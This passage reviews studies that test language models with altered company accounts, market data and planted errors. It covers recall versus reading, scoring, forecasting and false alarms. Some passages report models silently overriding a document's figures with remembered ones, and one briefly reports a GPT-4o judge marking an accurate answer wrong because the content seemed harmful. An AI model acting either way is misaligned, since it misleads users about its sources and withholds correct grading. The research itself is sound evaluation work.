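Larger models generally relied more on memory, as Longpre and colleagues had found. But the models tested had at most 32 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to the leading systems of late 2026. The results do suggest that how much a model relies on a document depends on the prompt, so a result from one prompt may not hold for another.

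### One altered revenue figure

The most direct evidence from finance is encouraging. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025) altered figures from company filings and asked models questions about them. The models gave the altered figure 99.7% of the time, and 99.5% of the time when the original figure was also present as a decoy, for example labelled as an earlier period or another part of the business.

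However, the models received short packets of evidence containing the answer rather than complete accounts, and according to the study, the altered figures did not form a fully consistent financial statement. The study is therefore good evidence that models can report an altered figure when someone points them to it. Summarising is harder because the model has to find the figure itself and keep everything that depends on it consistent.

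Suppose the company whose revenue rose from 400 to 480 had operating costs that rose from 360 to 432. Its operating profit was 40 and then 48, a margin of 10% in both years. A tester who changes only the 480, to 500, creates accounts that do not add up. If costs stay at 432, profit must rise to 68, which changes the tax, the net profit and the balance sheet. It is simpler to raise costs by 20 as well, which keeps profit at 48 and, if the extra sales and costs are all in cash, leaves the cash balance unchanged.

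| Where the change appears | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 480 | 500 |
| Revenue from services | 180 | 200 |
| Operating costs | 432 | 452 |
| Operating profit | 48 | 48 |
| Revenue growth | 20% | 25% |
| Operating margin | 10% | 9.6% |
| Services as a share of revenue | 37.5% | 40% |
| Management's comment | "Revenue rose by 80 and our margin held steady" | "Revenue rose by 100 and our margin slipped" |

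The comment about the margin has to change even though it contains no number. The old figure may also appear in a chart, a five-year record or the chairman's letter. But profit still grows by 20%, so a "20%" in the summary is not necessarily a mistake.

Several figures together reveal more than revenue alone:

| Revenue, growth and margin in the summary | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 500, 25%, 9.6% | The model read the altered accounts |
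| 480, 20%, 10% | It recalled the real results or received the old file |
| 500, 20%, 10% | It copied the new revenue but took the ratios from memory or from a passage the tester had missed |
| 500, 4.2%, 9.6% | It compared the new revenue with the old version of the same year, since 500/480 is about 1.042 |

The third row is the easiest for a tester to overlook. Copying stayed largely accurate in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, so a summary might well give the right revenue alongside growth or margin figures that belong to the original accounts. Their experiments did not involve accounts, though, and nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in financial summaries.

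### Faults in the alteration

A summary that gives the old figure does not prove that the model recalled it, because the tester may have left that figure somewhere the model could read it.

The easiest mistake is to change only one mention of a figure. The document then contains both versions, and a model that reports the old figure, 480, may have correctly read it there rather than remembered it. Repetition makes this worse. Sun and colleagues gave models two passages that disagreed. When the contradicting passage was repeated, the share of errors in which the model reported only the repeated version rose from 23% to 48%. If a report mentions revenue six times and the tester changes only one mention, the old figure has a similar advantage.

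*Reading Is Not Using* (2026) inserted invented risks into the annual reports of twelve American companies. To keep each report consistent, the researchers discarded any fact that would require changes in more than one place. This works for a legal settlement that appears in one note, but it would rule out revenue, which has to match in many places.

A tester who alters figures like revenue needs rules that keep the document consistent. Tighidet and colleagues wrote rules for each document so that parts still added up to totals, dates stayed in order and numbers stayed within a believable range. An AI model drafted the questions and rules, but people had to correct almost half of the question-and-answer pairs, and the work took about two hours per document. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), which alters financial news, also has a rule against changing numbers that are not financial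 quantities, such as the 17 in "iPhone 17".

Automatic replacement can produce nonsense without such rules. In one passage altered by Longpre and colleagues, America had "1000 sq metres farmers". The model answered 757,900, the number of agricultural workers in the same passage, which was arguably more sensible than the substitute. Human readers found the intended answer in 82% of a sample of altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals. Faults in the passages therefore probably caused some of the models' apparent failures.

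An old version can also remain in the conversation. If a user uploads the original accounts, asks for a summary and then uploads the altered accounts, the context contains both files and the first summary. The experiment by Jeripity Venkata suggests that a model's own earlier answer can make it less likely to accept a new figure. Starting a new conversation for each version removes this influence.

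Some systems divide a document into passages, store them in a search index and give the model only the few that seem relevant to the request. If nobody rebuilds the index after the document is altered, the system will retrieve the old passage, and the model may summarise it accurately. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, list outdated results from external tools as one cause of disagreement with a model's memory. Here the outdated result would agree with the memory, which makes the fault harder to spot. Saving the exact text the model received would expose the fault.

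A tester can separate recall from these faults by running the same alteration on an invented company. No model can remember an invented company's revenue, so if the old figure still appears in the summary, it must have come from the old text.

A pass can be misleading too, because the altered figure contradicts nothing the model remembers if it never knew the original. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that the memorisation ratio cannot distinguish a model that follows the document from one that has nothing to recall. *FIDES* (2026) deals with this by first asking each question without a document and excluding those the model gets wrong. This was the most common reason for rejecting a question, at 38% of the total rejected. The same check is easy to run for revenue and matters most for small companies, whose figures models tend to recall less well.

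### Scoring a model that flags the change

A model that remembers the real revenue could report the altered figure and warn the user about it. Whether this is a failure depends on what the test is measuring. Possible responses to the altered accounts include:

| Response | Reports the document's figure | Reveals the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| "Revenue was 500." | Yes | No |
| "The accounts give revenue of 500, but I recall a published figure of 480." | Yes | Yes |
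| "The company claims that revenue was 500." | Yes, with doubt | Only by implication |
| "Revenue was 480. The 500 in the accounts appears to be an error." | Only as an error | Yes |
| "Revenue was 480." | No | No |

The second response is the best of these for most users. It shows that the model read the document, and it gives the reader a reason to check the figure. The tester also learns more from it than from the first response, which a model could give without remembering anything. The last response is the worst, because the reader can't tell that the figure came from outside the document. The fourth at least lets the reader disagree, although it breaks an instruction to summarise only the document.

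*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which studies models that silently override documents, separates softened claims from accurate summaries followed by a comment. It counts phrases such as "according to the document" as a downgrade when the source presents a claim as fact. That would be too strict for accounts, since "according to the accounts" is a normal way to attribute a figure. A tester could instead score separately whether the summary reports the document's figure and whether it mentions a disagreement. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) similarly argues that systems should make their choice between sources visible.

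Hedged answers are common enough to affect a score. In the conversational version of Jeripity Venkata's experiment, DeepSeek V3 gave neither the remembered answer nor the false one 25.5% of the time. Models can also struggle to report both answers when two passages conflict. Sun and colleagues gave the five open models one passage that agreed with their memory and a plausible one that contradicted it, and the best model selected exactly the two correct answers in only 10.2% of cases.

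Scoring summaries with another language model can introduce the same conflict. Sun and colleagues describe a model that accurately repeated a passage of absurd dental advice, including polishing a tooth with sandpaper. GPT-4o was told to judge the response against the expected answer, but marked it wrong because the advice was harmful. In a sample of 50 responses, agreement corrected for chance was 0.79 between GPT-4o and human raters, compared with 0.90 between the two raters. A judge that remembers revenue of 480 might penalise a summary for correctly reporting the altered text's figure of 500. A simple program that compares the numbers avoids this risk.

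Outside a test, a model cannot tell why a figure differs from its memory. Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in *When Facts Change*, argue that it should consider whether the fact could have changed. For example, a baseball player may have changed teams since the model was trained, but his birthplace stays the same. The models they tested made little use of this distinction. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 58% of false passages about stable facts, compared with 94% for a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. But GPT-OSS-120B was also less likely to accept true passages about recent changes, giving the right answer from only 64% of them, compared with 83% for the smaller model. In their written reasoning, larger models often noted that a passage conflicted with their memory, but they did not act on it.

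Revenue for a past year usually doesn't change, but a company can restate it. If the accounts say 500 and the model remembers 480, the 500 could be a restatement, a typing error or a test, or the model's memory could be wrong. Replacing 500 with 480 would be right in some of these cases and harmful in others, while reporting 500 and mentioning 480 is useful in all of them. A tester who wants that response should ask for it, for example by telling the model to report the figures in the accounts and list separately any that differ from what it remembers. The result would then apply to users who give the same instruction, but most people who ask for a summary don't.

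## Forecasts and judgements made from altered accounts and market data

Summaries of accounts often include an outlook, as Bing's summary of Gap's results did. If the previous year's revenue was 400, a tester who changes this year's from 480 to 500 knows that growth should rise from 20% to 25%. But there is no formula for next year's profit or for whether an investor should sell the shares. A tester can still check whether such judgements depend on the accounts, but must first work out how they should change.

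### Predicting earnings from anonymous accounts

In the University of Chicago study mentioned earlier, *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo whether a company's earnings per share would rise or fall the following year. They gave the model two years of balance sheets and three years of income statements in one standard layout, with the company's name removed and the years replaced by labels such as t and t − 1. They used 150,678 sets of accounts from 1968 to 2021 and compared GPT-4 with professional analysts on 39,533 of them.

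One version of the prompt asked only for a prediction. Another told GPT-4 to work as an analyst would, by describing the main changes, calculating ratios and interpreting them before making a prediction.

| Method | Sample | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Assume last year's direction continues | With analysts | 49.1% |
| Analysts, within a month of the results | With analysts | 52.7% |
| Analysts, four to six months after the results | With analysts | 56.6% |
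| GPT-4, simple prompt | With analysts | 52.3% |
| GPT-4, step by step | With analysts | 60.4% |
| GPT-4, step by step | All accounts | 60.3% |
| Small neural network trained on the same two statements | All accounts | 60.1% |

The table lacks one useful comparison. Earnings rose in about 55.5% of cases, so a program that always predicted a rise would have beaten both the early analyst forecasts and GPT-4 with the simple prompt. It would also have done well on the study's other measure, the F1 score:

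F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of rises predicted correctly, FP the number of falls predicted as rises, and FN the number of rises predicted as falls. GPT-4 scored 63.5% on all accounts, but always predicting a rise would score 71%.

GPT-4's predictions still contain information. The published totals imply that it was right about roughly 62% of the rises and 58% of the falls, whereas always predicting a rise would get every fall wrong. But GPT-4 is about five percentage points more accurate overall than always predicting a rise, a smaller advantage than its eight points over the analysts.

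The comparison with analysts has another weakness. Analysts usually forecast adjusted earnings, but the study scored their forecasts against reported earnings, and the two measures moved in opposite directions in about 12% of cases. Kim and colleagues found similar results after removing those cases.

The repository arXiv has listed the paper as withdrawn since 20 February 2025. The researchers also summarised the study in an October 2024 policy brief, *Large Language Models and the Future of Financial Analysis*. Its publisher, SUERF, has replaced the text with a notice that the brief is "temporarily withdrawn for revision" at the author's request. The notice gives no details of what needs revising, and no revised version appears to be public. The figures above therefore come from a draft that the researchers may since have changed, though the withdrawal does not show that any particular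 result was wrong.

### Evidence against recall

Since the real outcomes were public, GPT-4 could have recalled them if it had recognised the companies. Kim and colleagues give several reasons to think it did not.

When asked to name the company and year from the anonymous accounts, GPT-4 could not make informed guesses. Other researchers have had less success with masked text, perhaps because a standard table of figures reveals less than a description of a business. The result is not conclusive, because Kotawala's experiment showed that a model can store a figure and still fail to give it when asked.

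The best evidence is a test on 2023 earnings. GPT-4 Turbo's training data end in April 2023, and the researchers obtained the 2023 figures in March 2024. They report similarly strong results for that year, but the sample is smaller and covers only one year, which might have been unusually easy or hard to predict.

GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply in 1974, 2008–09 and 2020, when an oil shock, a financial crisis and a pandemic hurt profits. The neural network, which the researchers trained only on earlier years, showed a similar pattern. If GPT-4 had recognised those years and used what it knew about them, it should have done unusually well, so these results are evidence that it did not. They are weaker evidence about whether it recognised individual companies in ordinary years.

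The researchers also trained a neural network to predict earnings from GPT-4's written analysis alone. It was right 59% of the time, and its forecasts had a correlation of 94% with GPT-4's own. They conclude that GPT-4's forecasts are based on the analysis. But the analysis includes a paragraph justifying the prediction, which will usually reveal the prediction however GPT-4 reached it. Changing a ratio in the analysis and having GPT-4 continue from there would better test whether the forecast depends on the analysis.

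Bradford Levy was more sceptical of this kind of research in *Caution Ahead* (December 2024). In experiments, Levy found that language models are extremely poor at numerical reasoning and that commercial models have significant look-ahead bias, meaning they use information from after the date of the forecast. Levy suggests that this bias may explain a large part of their apparent predictive success across various tasks, but the test on 2023 earnings is direct evidence against that explanation for earnings forecasts. A model with poor numerical reasoning could still reach 60% accuracy if the forecast needs only rough comparisons, such as whether margins have narrowed.

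In *Moneyball GPT's Playbook for Earnings Forecasts*, a study of 2,344 earnings press releases, GPT-4's earnings forecasts were less accurate than the analysts' consensus. They were more accurate for companies with clearer disclosures and more good public information about them. This could be because clear documents are easier to read, because models tend to remember more about well-covered companies, or both.

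### When altered accounts reduce accuracy to chance

One way to test whether a forecast depends on the accounts is to alter them and measure the change in accuracy. If accuracy falls to chance, the model may have been relying on recall, or the alteration may have destroyed the information that made the forecast possible. In the second case, even a model that read the accounts perfectly would do no better than chance.

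Suppose a tester gives each company the figures of another company chosen at random, then scores the forecasts against the original companies' earnings. The forecasts now have nothing to do with the outcomes. If the model predicts a rise in a share a of cases, and earnings actually rise in a share b, its expected accuracy is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

In the Chicago study, GPT-4 predicted that earnings would rise in 53% of cases, and they rose in 55.5%. Its expected accuracy after such an exchange would be 50.3%, however well it read the figures.

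The next table compares three idealised models, each 60% accurate on the original accounts. The first uses only ratios, the second recognises companies by name, and the third recognises them by their exact figures. Each model guesses when it loses the information it relies on.

| Accounts supplied | Uses ratios | Recognises names | Recognises exact figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 60% | 60% |
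| Figures exchanged between companies, names kept | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Every figure doubled, names kept | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Names removed, figures kept | 60% | 50% | 60% |

A model that keeps its score after the exchange is ignoring the figures. The exchange should lower the score of a model that uses ratios, but doubling every figure should leave its forecasts unchanged, because growth, margins and debt ratios stay the same. A fall to chance after doubling would be a bad sign, though it could come from weak arithmetic as well as from recall. Asking the model to report its ratios would help to separate these explanations. If the ratios are wrong, the model has an arithmetic problem. If they are right and only the forecasts get worse, the forecasts must have depended on something other than the ratios.

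Altering one company's accounts also makes a forecast hard to score. If a tester changes revenue from 480 to 500, nobody can say what the next year's earnings would have been. Scoring the forecast against the real company's earnings penalises a model that responds properly to the change.

The tester could instead specify only a direction, for example that higher costs should make the outlook worse, but even that can be wrong. In the Chicago study, assuming that last year's direction would continue was right only 49.1% of the time. A company whose profit has just collapsed may well recover, so a model that predicts a rise from worse accounts is not necessarily misreading them.

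### Trading systems given altered market data

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) altered the information given to five trading systems, each of which used the language model GPT-4o to decide what to buy or sell. The test covered ten large American technology and consumer companies, including Apple, Tesla and Nvidia, between January 2022 and June 2023. For each company, they picked 30 dates around significant market events.

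They altered the inputs in several ways:

- changing or deleting news, such as earnings reports and regulatory decisions;
- replacing past prices with historical averages or a random walk, a series in which each change is random;
- altering technical indicators, which traders calculate from past prices;
- altering company measures such as the ratio of share price to earnings.

Their main measure, prediction consistency, is the share of predictions that stay the same:

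PC = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ(original) = ŷᵢ(altered)].

Here N is the number of cases, ŷᵢ is the system's prediction in case i, and 1[…] equals 1 when the two predictions match and 0 otherwise. A second measure, confidence invariance, covers only the predictions that stayed the same. Subtracting it from 1 gives the average change in the system's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Trading system | Predictions unchanged | Average change in confidence when the prediction stayed the same |
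|---|---|---|
| FinMem | 82.1% | 0.13 |
| QuantAgent | 77.9% | 0.16 |
| FinAgent | 72.5% | 0.22 |
| FinCON | 71.4% | 0.25 |
| TradingAgents | 69.0% | 0.30 |

Li and colleagues say this proves that the systems are "primarily reciting memorized patterns". Their other experiments make recall plausible. GPT-4o and two other models scored over 85% on questions about share prices and market events from the same period. The five trading systems also earned total returns 50% to 72% lower in the second half of 2024, after GPT-4o's cutoff, than in the middle of 2021, although the market rose by a similar amount in both periods. But that comparison covers only one six-month period on each side of the cutoff.

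The unchanged predictions are much weaker evidence. If a share looks cheap at 12 times earnings, it may still look cheap at 13 times, so the decision to buy it should not change. Some alterations may also have created contradictions. If a tester replaces the prices with a random walk but leaves in a report of sharply rising profits, an investor could reasonably trust the report and still buy.

Predictions can also match by chance, particularly if a system usually gives the same one. If a system chose "buy" 80% of the time, "hold" 10% and "sell" 10%, at random, two of its predictions would match with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. It would score almost the same as TradingAgents without using its input or any memorised data. Fleiss' kappa would have corrected for chance agreement.

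The last column of the table suggests that the systems did respond to the alterations. Even when TradingAgents kept its prediction, its confidence changed by 0.30 on average. Some of that change could be random, since the researchers ran the systems at a temperature of 0.7 in their main comparison.

TradingAgents had a high share of unchanged predictions but still made money after the cutoff. Between July 2024 and June 2025, it earned more than simply holding the asset would have for all six assets tested: three American shares, two Chinese shares and Bitcoin. One year of returns cannot establish skill, but GPT-4o could not have memorised those prices.

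### An expected decision for each case

Prediction consistency needs an expected change for each case before it can show whether a system follows its data. If eᵢ is the right prediction after the alteration, a better measure is

A = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ(altered) = eᵢ].

Suppose the system's original prediction is right in each of 100 cases. The alteration should change the prediction in 30 cases and leave it unchanged in the other 70.

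| System | Predictions unchanged (PC) | Right after the alteration (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes exactly the 30 it should, correctly | 70% | 100% |
| Changes 30 of the 70 it should leave alone | 70% | 40% |
| Never changes | 100% | 70% |

The first two systems have the same prediction consistency, although one is perfect and the other is wrong more often than right. A tester should also report the two groups separately, because a system that ignores every alteration, as in the third row, still scores 70% overall but is wrong in all 30 cases where the prediction should change.

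Deciding on eᵢ is the hard part, because investors disagree about what to buy. A tester could give the system an explicit rule, such as "buy only if earnings rose and the price is below 15 times earnings", and alter the figures so that they cross one of the thresholds. This would test whether the system reads the data, but not whether its own investment judgement is good. Without a rule, the tester could limit the alterations to extreme ones, such as replacing a record profit with a bankruptcy filing, and ask several analysts in advance what the decision should be.

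If a test doesn't specify how the output should change, developers may also improve the score without improving the system. Li and colleagues built FactFin, which writes a trading strategy as computer code, and selected strategies partly for low prediction consistency on altered data. FactFin's consistency was then 24% to 34%, much lower than its rivals'. A program that chose at random between "buy", "hold" and "sell" would score about 33%. FactFin earned more than its rivals after the cutoff, so it was probably not choosing at random, but its prediction consistency alone could not show that.

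### Risks that a model finds but barely uses

A financial summary might mention a serious risk and still give an outlook that ignores it. *Reading Is Not Using*, an August 2026 study, inserted invented risks into the annual reports of twelve American companies and measured separately whether the model could find each risk and whether its outlook took the risk into account. Each risk had checkable figures, such as the amount of a legal settlement or how close the company was to breaking a loan condition.

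The researchers compared the model's judgement of a report containing the risk, J(T), with its average judgement of five versions that had a neutral paragraph of the same length instead, J(N₁) to J(N₅):

influence = J(T) − [J(N₁) + … + J(N₅)] / 5.

Averaging over five neutral paragraphs matters because any change to a text can shift a model's judgement slightly. The researchers then padded the company's material with unrelated accounting and legal text, to total lengths of 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. The padding doesn't change the facts about the company, so the risk should have the same influence at every length, even though nobody knows how large that influence should be.

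The table shows how many percentage points the risk added to each model's judgement. For most models, the judgement was the probability that the model would recommend selling the shares. For Qwen3.8-max, a commercial model, it was the estimated probability that the company would default within a year.

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, base version | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
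| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.5 | – | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 16.5 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 6.1 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

When the researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B directly about the risk, it gave the facts correctly for all twelve companies at every document length. But at 32,000 tokens and above, the risk affected its judgement no more than an irrelevant paragraph did. Qwen3.8-max also found the facts about as well in the longest documents as in the shortest. Gemini, however, found the risk for all twelve companies at 2,000 tokens but for only seven at 128,000.

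The evidence is weaker for the most capable model, Qwen3.8-max. Its result fell from 6.1 to 3.2, but with only twelve companies, the fall could be chance. Its judgements also remained sensitive to how bad the risk was. The researchers wrote seven versions of each risk, from nearly harmless to near default, and Qwen3.8-max kept 88% of the difference between its judgements of the two extremes at 128,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-9B kept less than a fifth, so it treated a near default as only slightly worse than a nearly harmless risk, although it could still usually tell which of two versions was worse.

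A version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training after the base stage behaved more strangely. In documents of 8,000 tokens or more, the risk made it less likely to recommend selling when the unrelated text came before the company's material, and more likely when that text came after. The researchers have no explanation, but lack of ability is an unlikely cause because this version was better than the base model at distinguishing severe risks from mild ones in short documents.

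The researchers repeated the test with risks that companies had disclosed themselves. They took 20 annual reports from after the models' training cutoffs, replaced a real disclosure in each with neutral text and removed its figures wherever else they appeared. When the most capable open model saw only a short excerpt, 16 clearly bad disclosures raised the probability of a sale by an average of 4.2 points. Across all 20 complete reports, the average effect was zero, even though the model found every disclosure when asked about it. The other information in a complete report could justify giving one risk less weight, so interpreting this result depends on the padded documents.

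Letting the model reason for longer did not restore the influence of the risk, and repeating the disclosure word for word near the decision helped little. Having the model summarise the report in sections and then judge the company from its notes was worse, because the notes left out the risk, so it had no influence even in the shortest documents. Asking a chatbot for an outlook based on its own earlier summary is a similar method.

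The remedy that worked was to add a short, structured statement of the risk's key facts just before the decision, while leaving the full report available. With this statement, the risk moved the judgement by 8.5 points at 128,000 tokens and had the expected effect for all twelve companies. This shift is larger than either Qwen3.5-9B or Qwen3.8-max showed in the shortest documents without the statement. The remedy makes a model use the risk, but it might also make the model give the risk too much weight. It also requires someone, or the model, to pick out the right risk in advance.

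The researchers describe the paper as a very preliminary draft. Its most detailed results come from the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, which they chose because they could examine its internal workings. Few people would use that model as a financial assistant.

### Different roles, same evidence

A model's judgement can also change while the accounts stay the same. In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,575 annual and quarterly reports from large American companies. They gave twelve open models different investor roles, such as a short seller, who profits when a share price falls, or a long-only investor, who buys shares but never sells short.

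Each model gave two scores between −1 (very negative) and +1 (very positive). The evidence score was supposed to be a neutral reading of passages from the report, while the personalised score could take the investor's aims into account. The expected change in the evidence score was therefore zero when only the role changed. The researchers used three arrangements:

- The role affected both the search for relevant passages and the model's reading of them.
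- The search was neutral, so every role received exactly the same passages.
- The passages were again the same, but the model acted as a neutral analyst and a stored note described the user's preferences.

The researchers call the note "memory", but it is part of the context and has nothing to do with recall from training.

If β₁ and β₂ are the average changes in the evidence score under the first two arrangements, |β₂| / |β₁| is the share of the role's effect that remains when the passages are identical. For the third arrangement, the researchers measured leakage, which is the change in the evidence score divided by the sum of the changes in both scores. If the user's preferences change the evidence score by 0.05 and the personalised score by 0.20, leakage is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.2. Leakage of 0 means the preferences affected only the personalised score, and 0.5 means they affected both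 equally.

| Model | Change in evidence score caused by role | Share remaining with identical passages | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 72% | 0.29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.30 | 82% | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.20 | 76% | 0.11 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.13 | 85% | 0.17 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.02 | 58% | 0.15 |
| Average of all twelve models | 0.20 | 69% | 0.19 |

On average, 69% of the effect remained when every role received the same passages, so most of it came from how the models interpreted the evidence rather than which evidence they received. Larger models were not consistently better, but Gemma-4-31B's evidence score stayed almost unchanged.

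The average of 0.20 overstates the effect of a typical role. The researchers averaged only the four strongest effects among the roles they matched with a user profile, and left out a fifth, the momentum trader, because its effect was close to zero. The models also saw only eight short passages from each report, so a different search method could make the choice of evidence matter more. All twelve models were open, so the results provide little evidence about the leading commercial systems.

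The study has no correct evidence score for any report, so Asaad and colleagues use the neutral analyst's score as a reference point, without assuming that it is right. If the short seller's evidence score for a report is −0.3 and the neutral analyst's is +0.1, at least one of them is wrong as a neutral reading of the same passages, but the difference does not show which is closer to the correct score.

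The problem was smaller when the prompt described the investor as the user instead of telling the model to be that investor. For the short seller, this change removed 51% to 87% of the remaining effect, depending on the model. Asking for separate neutral and personalised scores also helped, although some of the user's preferences still affected the neutral score in every model. Someone who wants a neutral outlook would therefore do better to leave the investor out of the prompt and ask for personalised advice in a separate conversation.

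## Errors planted in company accounts

Many of the figures in a company's accounts have to agree with one another, so a tester who changes one and leaves the rest alone creates a known error and can check whether a model finds it. This test has a right answer, whereas nobody can calculate the right outlook for a company. Panda ran this kind of test in *FINVERBENCH*, using the annual reports of 43 large American companies.

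### The figures that have to agree

According to the SEC's guide for investors, a balance sheet shows what a company owns and owes at one moment, an income statement shows what it earned and spent over a period, and a cash flow statement shows the money that moved in and out over a period.

Suppose the company whose revenue rose from 400 to 480 made a net profit of 36 after tax and paid its owners a dividend of 6. Its balance sheet might look like this:

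| Item | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 50 | 60 |
| Receivables (money customers owe) | 60 | 70 |
| Equipment | 190 | 200 |
| Total assets | 300 | 330 |
| Liabilities | 110 | 110 |
| Share capital | 100 | 100 |
| Retained earnings (profits kept in the company) | 90 | 120 |
| Total liabilities and equity | 300 | 330 |

Rules called accounting identities link these figures to each other and to the other two statements:

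- Assets equal liabilities plus equity, which here consists of share capital and retained earnings: 330 = 110 + 220.
- Net profit is the same on the income statement and at the start of the cash flow statement: 36.
- Opening cash plus the year's cash flows equals closing cash. Operations brought in 46: the profit of 36, plus 20 of depreciation (a cost that uses no cash), minus the extra 10 that customers owe. The company spent 30 on equipment and 6 on the dividend, so 50 + 46 − 30 − 6 = 60.
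- Retained earnings grow by net profit minus dividends: 90 + 36 − 6 = 120. In real accounts, other items such as share buybacks can also affect this line.

### Planting one error at a time

Panda started from accounts that satisfied the basic identities and followed the same steps each time:

1. Choose a kind of error, such as a net profit that differs between two statements. This determines which lines are candidates.
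2. Choose a size m of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% (25% in a few cases).
3. Raise or lower one line by that percentage at random, so that a value v becomes v ± |v| × m/100.
4. Record the kind of error, the line, both values and the size.

This produced 1,942 altered sets of accounts to go with the 43 unaltered ones. The small balance sheet shows how the procedure can go wrong. Raising receivables of 70 by 5% gives 73.5, but total assets stay at 330.

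| Version of the accounts | What the visible figures show | Is there an error to find? |
|---|---|---|
| Receivables of 73.5 | Assets add up to 333.5, not 330, and one figure has an odd decimal | Yes |
| Receivables rounded to 74 | Assets add up to 334, not 330 | Yes |
| Receivables raised by only 0.5%, to 70.35, then rounded | Receivables are 70 again | No |
| Receivables of 73.5, but that line left out | No sign of the alteration | Not enough information |
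| No alteration, but the equipment line left out | Visible assets add up to 130, not 330 | No |

All but one of these versions could mislead a tester. An odd decimal lets a model find the error without adding up the figures. Rounding can undo the alteration, and a missing line can hide an error or make correct accounts look wrong.

### Results on altered and unaltered accounts

Panda gave models 62 altered sets of accounts and all 43 unaltered ones. The prompt gave them a checklist of calculations to work through, then asked whether the accounts contained an error. Fourteen models completed the test. A fifteenth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had too many technical failures for its results to count.

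| Model | Altered accounts reported as wrong | Unaltered accounts reported as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
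| Ordinary program with 15 fixed rules | 51.6% | 0% |

The last column gives the rate of false alarms, or errors reported in accounts that contain none. Nine of the fourteen models raised false alarms on 95% to 100% of the unaltered accounts. If the test had contained only altered accounts, those nine would have looked almost perfect. The unaltered accounts act as controls and show that seven of the models gave a fixed answer, "there is an error", whatever they received.

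An overall score can hide the problem even when a test includes controls. On these 105 cases, always reporting an error gives an F1 score of 74.3%, while the rule-based program, which never raised a false alarm, scores only 68.1%. Nearly all the accounts in the full collection contain an error, so always reporting one would be right 97.8% of the time.

False alarms matter even more in practice, because most published accounts probably do not contain errors of this kind. If 10 sets of accounts in 1,000 did, a reviewer would receive about 9 correct alarms and 737 false ones at Qwen's rates. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms, but with only 43 controls, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8.2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The reviewer would then still receive about 81 false alarms.

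Claude Sonnet 4 is older than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which both flagged everything, so a newer model from the same company is not necessarily better at this. Panda cannot explain the difference. He ran each case once and accessed the models through different services, some with different settings, so the test doesn't rank them reliably.

### Why correct accounts looked wrong

GPT-4.1 raised 41 false alarms, and Panda read its explanation for each. In 39, he found that the arithmetic was right and the discrepancy was real but harmless. The test used simplified accounts with an average of 37 lines for the current year, and their totals included items that were not listed. For example, GPT-4.1 added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory and got $18.2 billion. Total current assets were $35.0 billion, so it reported an error. The other $16.8 billion was in assets that the simplified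 accounts left out.

The prompt made this mistake more likely. Its checklist included checking whether cash, receivables and inventory added up to total current assets, and for most large companies they don't. Panda also wrote a version of the prompt with a warning not to assume the visible lines are complete, but has not published results for it. The checklist may not be the only cause, since MiniMax M2.5 also flagged everything when Panda used prompts without one.

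The ordinary program had the same difficulty. With 15 rules that always held in the unaltered accounts, it raised no false alarms but missed about half the errors. When Panda extended it to 30 rules, including some that fail when lines are missing, it caught every error but also flagged every unaltered set. The models needed to identify when the accounts did not show enough to judge. A calculator would not have helped them, because their sums were mostly right.

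*PremiseSQL* (2026), a paper from outside accounting, tests whether models object to flawed requests for information from a database. The models seldom objected unprompted. They objected far more often when the prompt said there was a flaw, but partly because of that statement rather than anything in the request. Asking a model "What is wrong with these accounts?" could have the same effect.

### Odd decimals and other clues

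Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 errors partly because the alterations left visible traces. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out in accounts that otherwise use whole millions. Some of Claude's explanations mentioned such decimals, while others compared figures across statements, which is a proper check. One of these was based on a mismatch between a net profit of 103,868.64 on the cash flow statement and 101,832 on the income statement, but the altered figure also had an odd decimal.

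To separate the two explanations, Panda rounded the altered figures to the precision of the accounts and ran the test again. Claude's detection rate fell from 100% to 79% (49 of the 62 errors), still with no false alarms. Qwen 3's fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 66.1%. Panda did not test the other models this way.

The lower figure is the better guide to real accounts, though it may be slightly too low. The smallest changes were about $0.5 million, and the prompt included an instruction to ignore differences of up to one unit. In accounts stated in whole millions, a model that missed such a change would have been following that instruction.

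In 119 of the 1,942 altered sets, the changed line did not appear in the accounts that the model saw. Panda relabelled these sets as "not enough information" and left them out of the scores. Otherwise, a model would have lost marks for missing an error it could not see, and a model that flagged everything would have gained marks.

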